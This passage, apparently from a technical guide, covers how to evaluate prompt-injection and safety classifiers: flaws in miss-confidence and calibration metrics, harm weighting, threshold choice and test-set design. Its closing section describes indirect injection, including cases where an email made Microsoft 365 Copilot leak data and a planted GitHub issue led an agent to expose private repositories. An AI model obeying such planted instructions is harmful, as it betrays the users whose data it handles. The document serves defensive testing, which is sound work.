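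If the application uses only one threshold, the evaluation should use the same threshold in every slice. Picking the best threshold for each attack type doesn't show how the application would perform, because the application doesn't know the attack type when it checks the score.

A low miss rate can also come from flagging nearly everything. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful items, but it flagged 85% of the benign ones. Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate measures confidence, so reporting both still would not distinguish A from B.

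### The floor under confidence on misses

*S* does distinguish them, at 0.99 and 0.60. However, its range depends on the threshold. A miss scores below *t* by definition, so 1 − *p* is always greater than 1 − *t*, and so is the average:

$$S>1-t$$

*S* can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1 when the threshold is 0.5, but a threshold of 0.004 puts it above 0.996 for any detector.

This matters for the study that introduced *S*, in which Biswas used thresholds from 0.004 to 0.028 and found that *S* was always between 0.99 and 1.00. Biswas acknowledges the floor and, as a check, reports that the average score of the missed attacks was between about 0.001 and 0.007, which is two to thirty times lower than the threshold.

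*S* is more informative at one end of that range than at the other. On direct prompts, a detector from ProtectAI had a threshold of 0.028 and an *S* of 0.999, so its missed attacks scored about 0.001 on average, far below the threshold. On instructions hidden in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a threshold of 0.004 and an *S* of 0.998, which implies an average of about 0.002. Misses spread evenly between zero and the threshold would have the same average, so *S* adds almost nothing here to what the threshold already implies.

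A simple way to avoid the floor is to report the raw scores of the misses, including the median and the highest, alongside the cut-off *t*. Readers can then see whether the misses cluster near zero or just below *t*.

Raw scores are hard to compare between detectors, though, because 0.002 may be a typical benign score for one and an unusually high one for another. It helps to calculate the share of benign inputs that score below each miss, counting ties as half. Suppose two detectors have a threshold of 0.004 and all their misses score 0.002, so that *S* is 0.998 for both. In the first, 97% of benign inputs score below 0.002 and none scores exactly that, so lowering the threshold slightly, to 0.002, would catch every miss and flag only 3% of benign inputs. In the second, only 30% of benign inputs score below 0.002, so the same change would flag 70% of them, because the detector can't separate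 these attacks from ordinary text.

Ranks stay the same if a developer rescales the scores. The average rank over all attacks equals the AUROC, so the average over the misses alone shows how well the detector separates those attacks from benign inputs. The benign inputs have to come from the same slice as the attacks. An evaluator should compare a missed injection in an email with harmless emails, since harmless chat prompts may have quite different scores.

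Another weakness of *S*, which no choice of threshold removes, is that it can rise when a detector gets better. The classifier in the first section missed 52 attacks at a threshold of 0.7, of which 25 scored 0.40 and 27 scored 0.01, so its *S* was 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the first group and leaves 27 misses, but *S* rises to 0.99 because only the most confident misses remain. *S* also doesn't depend on the number of misses, so it would be 0.99 for one miss scored 0.01 or for a thousand. Biswas did not report *S* when there were fewer than ten misses.

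### Errors averaged over all attacks

The attack-only error includes the attacks that the detector catches as well as those it misses. Biswas defines it as a calibration error with bins, but the bins have no effect. Every attack has a true label of 1 and no score can exceed 1, so all the gaps have the same sign and simply add up. With *m* as the miss rate and *C* as the average of 1 − *p* over the caught attacks,

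$$\text{attack-only error}=m\,S+(1-m)\,C$$

The second term, from caught attacks, can be the larger one. Biswas's clearest example of a hidden calibration failure is the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on harmful instructions in documents, where pooled ECE was 0.062 and attack-only error was 0.907. The model missed 22% of these attacks with an *S* of 0.998, so misses account for only 0.22 of the 0.907. The other 0.69, about three quarters, comes from attacks the model caught. Its threshold was 0.004, so it would flag an attack scored 0.01, but that attack would still add 0.99 to the sum.

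Despite its author's name for it, attack-conditional calibration error, this figure mixes calibration with discrimination. The two are easiest to separate when the scores are perfectly calibrated. With base rate *μ*, the average score of attacks is then $\mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mu$, and the resolution term of the Brier score is $\mathbb{E}[p^2]-\mu^2$. Combining them gives

$$\text{attack-only error}=(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{\text{resolution}}{\mu(1-\mu)}\right)$$

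The fraction is the share of the possible resolution that the detector achieves. After recalibration, detector A achieves 0.0058 out of 0.0099, or 59%, and its attack-only error is 0.41. All of this error comes from imperfect discrimination, not miscalibration. Detector C, by contrast, is about as badly calibrated as possible at a base rate of 1%, but its attack-only error is zero.

The Brier score on attacks squares each shortfall, so it gives more weight to confident misses. In the table, the ratio between A and B is 2.7 on this score and 1.6 on attack-only error. Separate Brier scores for each class are older than safety classifiers. *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* (Wallace and Dahabreh, 2012) used them to show that standard training gave members of rare classes probabilities that were too low, even though overall calibration appeared good. In a later medical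 study, *Towards a data-driven system for personalized cervical cancer risk stratification*, six models had Brier scores of 0.02 to 0.08 on women whose true state was normal and 0.64 to 0.86 on women with low-grade or high-grade abnormalities. The study concludes that the models were strongly biased towards the normal state. That may be right, but a class's rarity can produce such a gap even when the scores are calibrated.

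Wallace and Dahabreh's remedy was to average many models, each calibrated on a sample with equal numbers of both classes. They report much better results on the rare class with little effect on overall calibration. Balancing the training data can also distort scores, so Collell, Prelec and Patil (2018) keep the natural proportions in *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving*. The Brier score on attacks cannot reveal such a distortion. Scoring every input 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 on attacks, which is better than detector A's 0.39, even though A catches 60 attacks with a single false alarm.

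*S*, attack-only error and the Brier score on attacks are often reported together, but they all summarise the same quantity, 1 − *p* on attacks, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. Biswas states that they agree by construction. The Brier score on attacks always lies between the square of the attack-only error and the error itself. With an attack-only error of 0.907, the Brier score had to be between 0.82 and 0.91, and the measured value was 0.893. An independent check needs other information, such as the scores of benign inputs or whether the missed attacks work against the model behind the detector.

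### Calibration error by class and by slice

Another approach is to compute ECE separately for harmful and benign items. Hu does this with the version of ECE that bins the model's confidence in its verdict. For OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items, ECE was 0.127 for the pooled items, 0.310 for harmful items and 0.063 for benign ones.

Binning by confidence lets errors cancel again, because caught and missed attacks with equal confidence land in the same bin. Suppose a detector scores 90 attacks 0.9 and 10 attacks 0.1. All 100 verdicts have 90% confidence and 90% of them are right, so the ECE on attacks is zero, even though the detector missed 10 attacks with 90% confidence. The attack-only error is 0.18. Llama-3.1-8B had a confidence-binned ECE of just 0.030 on harmful items, although it missed 8% of them.

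Changing the bins doesn't solve the other problem with this measure. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* repeated its class-by-class comparison with different numbers of bins, and the error stayed much higher for the positive class, so a binning artefact is unlikely. But the cause described in the previous section, the rarity of positive cases, doesn't depend on the binning.

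Worst-slice ECE is the largest ECE among a set of slices. Each slice includes both benign and harmful inputs, so the metric still measures calibration, and it identifies the slice with the least trustworthy scores. For detector A, that slice is documents, with an ECE of 0.07. But worst-slice ECE doesn't measure misses. Scoring every document 0.08 would reduce that slice's ECE to zero without catching any attacks.

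Chance also inflates the measured ECE of the worst slice. Hu relies mainly on pooled ECE because estimates from small groups are biased upward. Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector gives a score of 0.2 to all 25 inputs in a slice. The expected number of attacks is 5, but the actual number will vary, so the measured ECE will average about 0.06 instead of zero. With 20 such slices, the highest measured ECE will average about 0.17.

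Weighting each slice by its size reduces this noise. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, define the error as

$$\sup_{c,\,w}\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\left[c(X)\,w(p)\,(Y-p)\right]\bigr|$$

where *X* is the input, *Y* is its label, *c* selects a slice and *w* selects a range of scores. A small slice contributes little to the expectation, so random errors in it matter little. For a finite list of slices and score ranges, the estimation error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of combinations. Their analysis covers the case where the evaluator has labelled examples of the positive class only, plus unlabelled data. But the weighting also shrinks real faults in small slices, as the previous section showed, so it is better to report unweighted figures with the number of inputs and an interval for each slice.

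### Measures that weight confident errors

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of all test items that a guard model misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. This measure is easy to explain and clearly separates A from B. But A confidently misses 40% of the attacks, and these misses come to only 0.4% of the inputs because the denominator includes benign ones. The measure also counts false alarms, which account for all of C's 99%.

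Dividing confident misses by the number of attacks fixes both faults. This gives the share of attacks that the detector passes with a score below 0.1. If the detector's threshold is 0.1 or lower, every miss scores below 0.1, so this share equals the miss rate and has the same problem as *S*.

Log loss uses no fixed cut-off. An attack scored 0.40 adds 0.92 to the total, one scored 0.01 adds 4.6, and one scored 0.0001 adds 9.2. Lek and colleagues note that log loss penalises confident errors more than ECE or the Brier score does. An attack scored zero would make log loss infinite, so evaluators replace zeros with a small number, and this arbitrary choice can determine the result.

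Over all inputs, log loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Benign inputs dilute it as they dilute ECE. Detector A's log loss is 1.85 on attacks but 0.029 overall. Even without dilution, a low log loss doesn't imply few misses. Hu's data were balanced, and OLMo-2-7B had the lowest log loss of the five ranked models as well as the highest miss rate. It was also the least overconfident of them, and log loss can favour many mild errors over fewer extreme ones.

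*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) averages log loss separately over each class and gives the two averages equal weight. Detector A's loss is then 0.93, so its misses are no longer hidden. But a detector that scores every input 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and appears better. Equal weighting treats attacks as if they were half of all inputs, so it penalises scores suited to a base rate of 1%.

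The calibrated size ratio from the previous section also weights confident errors heavily. Martin-Maroto and colleagues define it over all verdicts. If the evaluator restricts it to inputs that the detector passed, the only errors are misses, and it becomes

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{1}{n_{\text{pass}}}\sum_{\text{misses}}\frac{1}{p}$$

The ratio is about 1 for calibrated scores because a share *p* of the inputs scored *p* are attacks, and each attack counts as 1/*p*. The documents have a ratio of 8, so a calibrated detector would need a set eight times as large to produce these misses by chance.

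Martin-Maroto and colleagues also derive the ratio's standard deviation if the scores are calibrated. It is 0.44 for the documents, so a ratio of 8 is almost 16 standard deviations above 1, and luck is not a plausible explanation. They convert this distance into a "risk probability", which is one minus the p-value of a statistical test, not the probability that the scores are overconfident.

They applied the ratio to fifteen ordinary classification datasets, using ensembles of decision trees. With the original scores, the ratio was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets. After Platt scaling, which corrects scores by fitting a smooth curve, it was that high on none. After isotonic regression, which fits a step function to observed frequencies, it was that high on ten, and the average ratio was over 300,000. Isotonic regression assigns a score of exactly 0 to the lowest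 step if it contains no positive cases, and exactly 1 to the highest if it contains no negative ones. It could therefore lower a safety classifier's ECE while creating new confident misses.

A single item can dominate the ratio. Among 10,000 passed inputs, one attack scored 0.00001 adds 10 to the ratio, and so does one benign input with the same score if it is mislabelled as an attack. Martin-Maroto and colleagues also caution that a good result applies only to data like the test set, and that they have not studied small samples in detail.

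### Harm is separate from confidence

None of these measures reflects how much damage a missed attack does. One injected instruction might make an assistant answer in emoji and another might make it send a customer's records to a stranger, but each counts as one attack. Biswas calls *S* "severity", but *S* does not measure damage.

A harm weight is a number representing the damage that one missed attack of a given kind would do. Suppose a test set has 90 attacks with a weight of 1 and 10 with a weight of 50.

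| Detector | Light attacks missed | Heavy attacks missed | Miss rate | Harm-weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| Y | 2 | 4 | 6% | 2 + 4 × 50 = 202 |

Y has the lower miss rate, but its misses do about 20 times as much damage. *S* could be 0.99 for both.

Multiplying harm by confidence to get a single index would mix two different facts. If the application passes everything below the threshold, a missed attack does the same damage whether it scored 0.01 or 0.40. Confidence matters when something later in the system uses the score, such as a rule that sends borderline inputs to a reviewer. With separate figures, an operator can see how much damage the misses would do and how many of them a review rule could catch.

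The weights are a judgement about consequences, so the organisation that runs the application should set them, with advice from people who know what the model can access and whom a miss would hurt. The developer of a general-purpose detector can't know the consequences, because the same injection may be trivial against a summariser and serious against an agent with access to a bank account. Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the results, because it is easy to find weights afterwards that favour a preferred detector. Publishing the number of misses of each kind lets readers apply their own weights.

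Nobody can defend a weight of exactly 50, but the comparison may not depend on it. If the heavy weight is *w*, X has a weighted miss total of 10 and Y has 2 + 4*w*, so X is better for anyone who considers a heavy attack more than twice as bad as a light one. Suppose detector Z misses 40 light attacks and 3 heavy ones, for a total of 40 + 3*w*. At a weight of 50, Z's total is 190, slightly better than Y's 202, but Y is better if the weight is below 38. An evaluator should report this switching point and avoid declaring a winner if reasonable people could disagree about whether the true weight is above or below it.

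Small counts can matter more than the weights. Y missed 4 of 10 heavy attacks, and the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate on them runs from 12% to 74%. The cost also depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. To estimate damage in use, the evaluator has to multiply the miss rate for each kind of attack by its weight and by the number of those attacks the application is likely to receive.

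False alarms have costs too. Hu compares moderators by

$$R=(1-\pi)\,\text{FA}+\pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

where *π* is the base rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate and *λ* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost in most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B did best when harmful content was rare.

Hu compares the models only with each other, but the comparison should also include using no moderator, which has an expected loss of *πλ*. By Hu's average error rates, OLMo-2-7B has a lower expected loss than Qwen2.5-32B only if *πλ*/(1 − *π*) is below 0.19, and a lower expected loss than no moderator only if it is above 0.21. On these figures, OLMo-2-7B is never the best choice, because when harmful content is rare enough for its low false-alarm rate to give it an advantage over Qwen2.5-32B, letting everything through has an even lower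 expected loss.

### From costs to a threshold

Costs also determine where the threshold should be, provided that the scores are calibrated. Passing an input with score *p* has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or equally cheap, when *p* is at or above

$$t^*=\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}+\text{cost of a miss}}$$

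If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an input is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. An input scored 0.01 should therefore be flagged, even though the score looks like a confident "safe". Passing it has an expected loss equal to 10 false alarms, compared with 0.99 for flagging it.

The formula also works in reverse. A threshold *t* makes sense for calibrated scores only if a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.004 implies that a miss is 249 times as bad. The threshold of 0.7 that the *ALERT* benchmark applied to Perspective scores would imply that a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss.

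Even a standard accuracy measure can imply a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Collell and colleagues prove that, when the predicted probabilities are correct, a threshold equal to the base rate maximises the average of the accuracy on each class. At a base rate of 1%, anyone who chooses a threshold to maximise this average therefore treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without meaning to.

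The threshold should vary with the damage a miss would do on each input. *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan) identifies decisions whose costs differ by example as a case that needs well-calibrated probabilities. If an assistant can only summarise text and a missed injection does as much harm as 10 false alarms, the threshold is 0.09, and an email scored 0.01 can pass. If the assistant can also transfer money and a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold falls to about 0.001, and the same email should not pass.

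All this depends on calibration at very low scores, which is hard to verify. If a score of 0.001 is calibrated, 10,000 inputs with that score should include only about 10 attacks. A more practical method is to try many thresholds on labelled data, add up the harm from misses and false alarms at each, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. This doesn't require calibrated scores, but the counts have to reflect the base rate and the mix of attacks in real use.

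### What to report together

A few measures cover these questions. The table lists them by slice for detector A at a threshold of 0.5, assuming that the operator gave attacks in documents a harm weight of 5 and all other attacks a weight of 1.

| Measure | Documents | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and benign inputs tested | 40 and 460 | 60 and 9,440 |
| Miss rate | 100% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 0.01% |
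| Scores of misses: median and highest | 0.01 and 0.01 | no misses |
| Median rank of misses among the slice's benign inputs | 50% | no misses |
| Attacks among passed inputs: predicted and actual | 5 and 40 | 94 and 0 |
| Harm-weighted cost of misses | 200 | 0 |

The rank is 50% because every missed attack has the same score as all 460 benign documents. Any threshold low enough to catch one of these attacks would flag all 500 documents, so the operator would need a detector that can distinguish these attacks from benign documents.

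## Designing the test set, slices and threshold

All these measures depend on choices the evaluator makes before the detector scores anything. A sensible order is to define what counts as an attack, choose slices, find matching benign inputs for each slice, remove duplicates, then set the threshold on one source of data and apply it unchanged to every slice. Skipping a step can make a poor detector look good or produce misses that aren't real. Biswas discarded three measurements of prompt-injection detectors for such reasons before the published results.

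### Defining an attack and the text to score

The unit of detection, the text that a detector scores as one item, should be the same in the test as in use. In one discarded measurement, Biswas gave the detectors injected instructions without the emails or tables that would normally contain them. "Answer in French" is an ordinary request if a user types it and an injection if somebody hides it in an email, so no detector could reliably classify the words alone. Biswas therefore added each instruction to the end of a host document and scored the whole text.

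Biswas discarded another measurement because it counted harmless instructions as missed attacks. The instructions came from BIPIA, a public benchmark of instructions to plant in documents, and included requests to recommend a book or summarise a report. On average, the detectors scored these supposed attacks about the same as benign documents. Biswas decided that a low score for a book recommendation was arguably right and kept only seven categories. Two of them, scams and misinformation, add harmful content. The other five, which Biswas calls hijacks, only change how the model answers, such as making it reply in a cipher or in emoji.

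Confidence on misses (*S*) did not reveal either mistake. It was about 0.99 for both the bare instructions and the full BIPIA set, and 0.99 to 1.00 in the published results. A high *S* therefore does not show that a test is sound.

The definition of an attack remains debatable even after this filtering. Biswas gives translating a response as an example of a harmless instruction, but translation is one of the five hijack categories. ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model each missed 104 of the 150 hijacks, or 69%. Excluding the 30 translation attacks lowers their miss rates only to 64% and 66%, but the choice could matter more in other tests. Evaluators should therefore write down their definition before scoring anything and report borderline categories separately. To decide what counts as an attack, they can ask whether the operator would object if the model obeyed the instruction.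 A planted book recommendation may not matter to someone summarising email, but the owner of a shopping assistant would probably consider it an attack.

### Choosing slices and matching benign inputs

Slices should separate inputs that the detector might score differently. Biswas used five:

| Slice | Text scored | Attacks | Benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | Prompt | 263 | 399 |
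| Harmful instructions in documents | Document | 60 | 778 |
| Hijack instructions in documents | Document | 150 | the same 778 |
| Jailbreaks | Prompt | 396 | 398 |
| Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks | Prompt | 0 | 339 |

These slices leave out some important cases. Every injected instruction was at the end of its document, and Biswas reports that the document inputs had a median length of only 19 tokens and a maximum of 206. The results are therefore weak evidence about instructions in the middle of a long web page. Position and length would both be useful additional slices.

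Each slice needs benign inputs of the same kind as its attacks. Biswas learned this from the remaining discarded measurement, which used a detector trained for the study on direct prompts. On documents, it flagged nearly everything, including the benign ones. A test with only attacks would have shown a very low miss rate, but the detector was recognising unfamiliar kinds of text, and its AUROC on the documents was only about 0.62. Biswas switched to released detectors, but they can have a milder form of the same problem. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of harmless documents.

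Using the same documents with and without an injection gives a closer match, but if only the injected versions contain instructions, a detector could do well by flagging any instruction. The benign set should therefore include documents with harmless instructions, such as a request to reply by Friday. The BIPIA categories that Biswas dropped could supply these if the operator agrees that they are harmless.

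### Removing duplicates

A detector may have memorised a test item that also appears in its training data. Repeated attacks within the test set make the miss rate look more precise than it is.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, describe a way to find near-copies as well as exact ones. They work for the vendor of Gate, the detector they tested. They break each text into overlapping strings of five characters and compare two texts by the share of strings they have in common, called the Jaccard similarity:

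$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two sets of strings. Texts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more form a group, and each group goes entirely into either the training data or the test data. However, Gate's main results come from a random split that ignores these groups. Goehausen and Sousa use the grouped split only as a secondary check.

Biswas applied the same similarity test to three of the sources and found no overlap between them, though 4.4% of the direct-injection set had a near-copy within that set. The test can't detect paraphrases or translations, because they share few strings with the original. Goehausen and Sousa plan to add comparisons based on meaning.

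### Testing on datasets the detector has not seen

Even without duplicates, a detector can learn to recognise a dataset's style instead of the attacks in it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, measured how much this inflates results. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Its classifiers were linear probes, simple models that compute a score from a language model's internal activations as it processes the text.

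In ordinary cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles all the data, splits it into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this for each part. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. Fomin trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Across four language models, ordinary cross-validation inflated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

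Six datasets come with their own test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on each with and without training on the same source:

| Dataset | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attacks only) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (benign emails only) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
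| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Mosscap contains only attempts to extract a password, so every error on it is a miss, and the miss rate rose about fortyfold, from 0.5% to 20.6%. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them may not mean much.

Fomin merged two similar datasets for this test, which left 17. Eleven of them contain only attacks or only benign texts, so a classifier can get the label right just by recognising the source. A classifier that Fomin trained to name the source was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. But the gap was still 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets with mixed labels, so single-label datasets don't explain all of it. Duplicates don't explain it either, as Fomin found that 10.5% of texts had exact copies in other datasets,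 all of them benign, and expects that removing them would widen the gap.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. If $w_j$ is the weight a classifier gives to feature *j*, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out of training, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

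A retention near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as dataset shortcuts. They made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend on the cut-off, and Llama's ranges from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Removing the 14 shortcuts found in Llama hardly changed performance, so Fomin does not claim they cause the gap.

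Leaving out one dataset can still be too lenient a test if a similar one remains. When Fomin left out the two datasets containing direct harmful requests one at a time, accuracy on those requests was 71.1%. It fell to 44.6% when all such requests were left out together. Neither test measures how a detector handles attackers who adapt to it.

An evaluator who buys a finished detector can't retrain it with one dataset held out. The nearest substitute is to test it on attacks written for the evaluation or published after the detector's release. Public benchmarks may contain attacks that were in the detector's training data. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that several of these benchmarks are in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern foundation model.

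### Setting one threshold and freezing it

A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Gate missed 1.1% of attacks and flagged 4.2% of benign inputs. At the threshold Goehausen and Sousa chose to keep false alarms to 1%, it missed 4.6% of attacks.

Comparisons between detectors should therefore use matched operating points, meaning thresholds that give each detector the same false-alarm rate. On ILION-Bench, a set of 400 role-play prompts, Gate had an F1 of 74.6% at its usual threshold, and a competitor, Lakera Guard, had 80.9%. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks.) But Lakera Guard flagged 29.5% of the benign prompts. At a threshold that gave Gate the same false-alarm rate, its F1 was 83.9%, higher than Lakera Guard's.

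That reversal is weak evidence that Gate is better. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that they chose the matched threshold on the same prompts they then scored, which slightly inflates Gate's score. They also trained Gate on other prompts from the same benchmark during cross-validation, while Lakera Guard's figure comes from an outside test of a finished product. The gaps Fomin measured are large enough that this training advantage alone could account for a 3-point lead.

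The evaluator should use the application's existing threshold if it has one, and otherwise choose one using data from a single source and keep it fixed, as Biswas did. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold at the score that 99% of the 399 benign direct prompts fell below, then used that threshold for every slice. This imitates a developer who sets up a detector on a public benchmark and then receives different traffic.

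Freezing the threshold matters because the best value can vary widely between sources. In Fomin's test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. Retuning the threshold for each slice is useful only later, to find the cause of misses. Goehausen and Sousa also apply one threshold everywhere, but they choose it using results from all 16 of their benchmarks, so their headline figures don't show whether it would work on a new source.

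A frozen threshold can still be imprecise if few benign prompts score above it. Only four of Biswas's 399 benign prompts did, so the true false-alarm rate on such prompts could be from about 0.3% to 2.6%. With 4,000 prompts and 40 above the threshold, the range would be about 0.7% to 1.4%. Biswas's confidence intervals for the miss rate treat the threshold as exact, so they omit this uncertainty.

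### How many attacks each slice needs

A slice with no misses doesn't prove that the detector catches everything. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* attacks is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-m)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The table shows this upper bound and, for comparison, the 95% interval when the detector misses 20% of the attacks. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples.

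| Attacks in the slice | Upper bound after no misses | Interval after missing 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10% to 37% |
| 60 | 5% | 12% to 32% |
| 300 | 1% | 16% to 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 18% to 23% |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 13 of Biswas's 60 harmful instructions in documents, a miss rate of 0.22 with an interval of 0.12 to 0.33. The model might therefore miss as few as one in eight such attacks or as many as one in three.

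Biswas calculated that interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed attacks and recalculates the miss rate. This works poorly when misses are rare. If the detector caught all 60 attacks, every new sample would also contain no misses, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%. The textbook formula based on the central limit theorem has the same fault. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such formulas usually give error bars far too small on small benchmarks, and advise against using the formulas with fewer than a few hundred items.

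All these calculations assume that the attacks are independent, but test sets often reuse the same few instructions. If an evaluator puts 10 instructions into 30 documents each, the 300 attacks carry less information than 300 different instructions would. With *k* copies of each instruction and a correlation *ρ* between the results for copies of the same one, the effective number of attacks is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

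With *k* = 30 attacks per instruction and a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5 between attacks that share an instruction, the 300 attacks give about as much information as 19 independent ones. Adding new instructions would help far more than adding documents. A bootstrap should resample whole groups of attacks that share an instruction.

The test set needs enough misses as well as enough attacks, because *S* averages over misses alone. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a detector misses three attacks, with scores of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40. *S* is 0.86, but without the last miss it would be 0.99. If there were 30 misses and the other 29 scored 0.01, the 0.40 would lower *S* only from 0.99 to 0.98.

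Biswas's minimum of ten misses is fairly low. By the same reasoning as for the miss rate, if all ten observed misses score near zero, up to 26% of the detector's misses overall could still be borderline. With four observed misses, the figure is 53%. Getting ten misses can require a large slice. At a true miss rate of 5%, 200 attacks produce ten misses on average, but a 95% chance of at least ten requires about 310.

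### Finding slices nobody defined

An evaluator can choose slices only for weaknesses that somebody has thought of. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method can find others, because it groups inputs with similar calibration errors into regions. It penalises regions with too few inputs, since otherwise it could put every input in its own region and report random variation as a pattern.

In 18 of the 48 combinations of language model and dataset, the worst region's calibration error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. On average, that region contained 41% of the test examples. The method evidently finds broad problems, but these results don't show that it would find an attack type that makes up 1% of the data.

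People can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used software to choose which comments from a toxicity dataset to label as belonging to a particular slice or not. Choosing the comments on which the software was least certain worked best. A few hundred labels were enough to identify comments about women or Christians accurately. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as comments they found sad, were harder to identify, and for some of them accuracy barely improved with nearly 1,000 labels. The dataset already marked which comments belonged to each slice, so the experiment tested whether the method could recover known groups. It did not test whether the method could find groups on which a classifier fails.

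Chance inflates the worst slice's miss rate just as it inflates the worst slice's ECE. Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of 20% in each of 20 slices of 30 attacks. On average, the worst slice will show a miss rate of 34% and the best 8%. If the evaluator tests each slice separately at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 64%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of slices. With 20 slices, the upper bound on the miss rate of a slice with no observed misses then becomes about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so each slice needs twice as many attacks to reach the same bound.

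This correction doesn't work for an automated search, which in effect considers a huge number of possible slices. To measure the problem, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the labels in their training and validation data, which removed any real pattern, and reran the search 20 times for each of six combinations. In three of them, the search still found regions with an average excess error of 0.025 to 0.063. The highest average was nearly half the 0.135 excess found with the real labels for the same combination.

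The safest approach is to search for slices in one half of the data and measure their miss rates in the other, keeping all copies of an attack in the same half. If the second half contains too few attacks from a suspicious slice, the evaluator should collect or write more and score them at the frozen threshold.

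## What tests of prompt-injection detectors found

A prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker types an instruction into the prompt, or indirect, where the attacker plants it in material that the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. The benchmark in *AlignSentinel* (2026) includes both kinds, with direct injections in user prompts and indirect ones in tool responses.

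The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) explains that indirect injection is possible because a language model reads trusted instructions and untrusted content as one stream of text, with no reliable separation between them. The victim is usually the user, who may never see the planted text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes two cases in real products. In one, an attacker's email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. In the other, an agent read a planted message in a public GitHub issue and then exposed information from private repositories.

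### Four detectors at a fixed threshold

In June 2026, Biswas tested three small released classifiers (ProtectAI's detector and the two Prompt Guard 2 models) and one general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on both kinds of injection. Biswas used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge of whether a text contained a prompt injection.

Biswas fixed each classifier's threshold at the value that flagged 1% of the benign direct prompts: 0.028 for ProtectAI's detector, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 0.021 for the smaller one. Biswas set the judge's threshold the same way. The table covers the four slices that contain attacks, with the share of attacks in brackets. Biswas gave no pooled ECE for Qwen and no *S* on jailbreaks for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, which missed only four of them.

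| Slice | Detector | Miss rate | *S* | Pooled ECE | Attack-only error |
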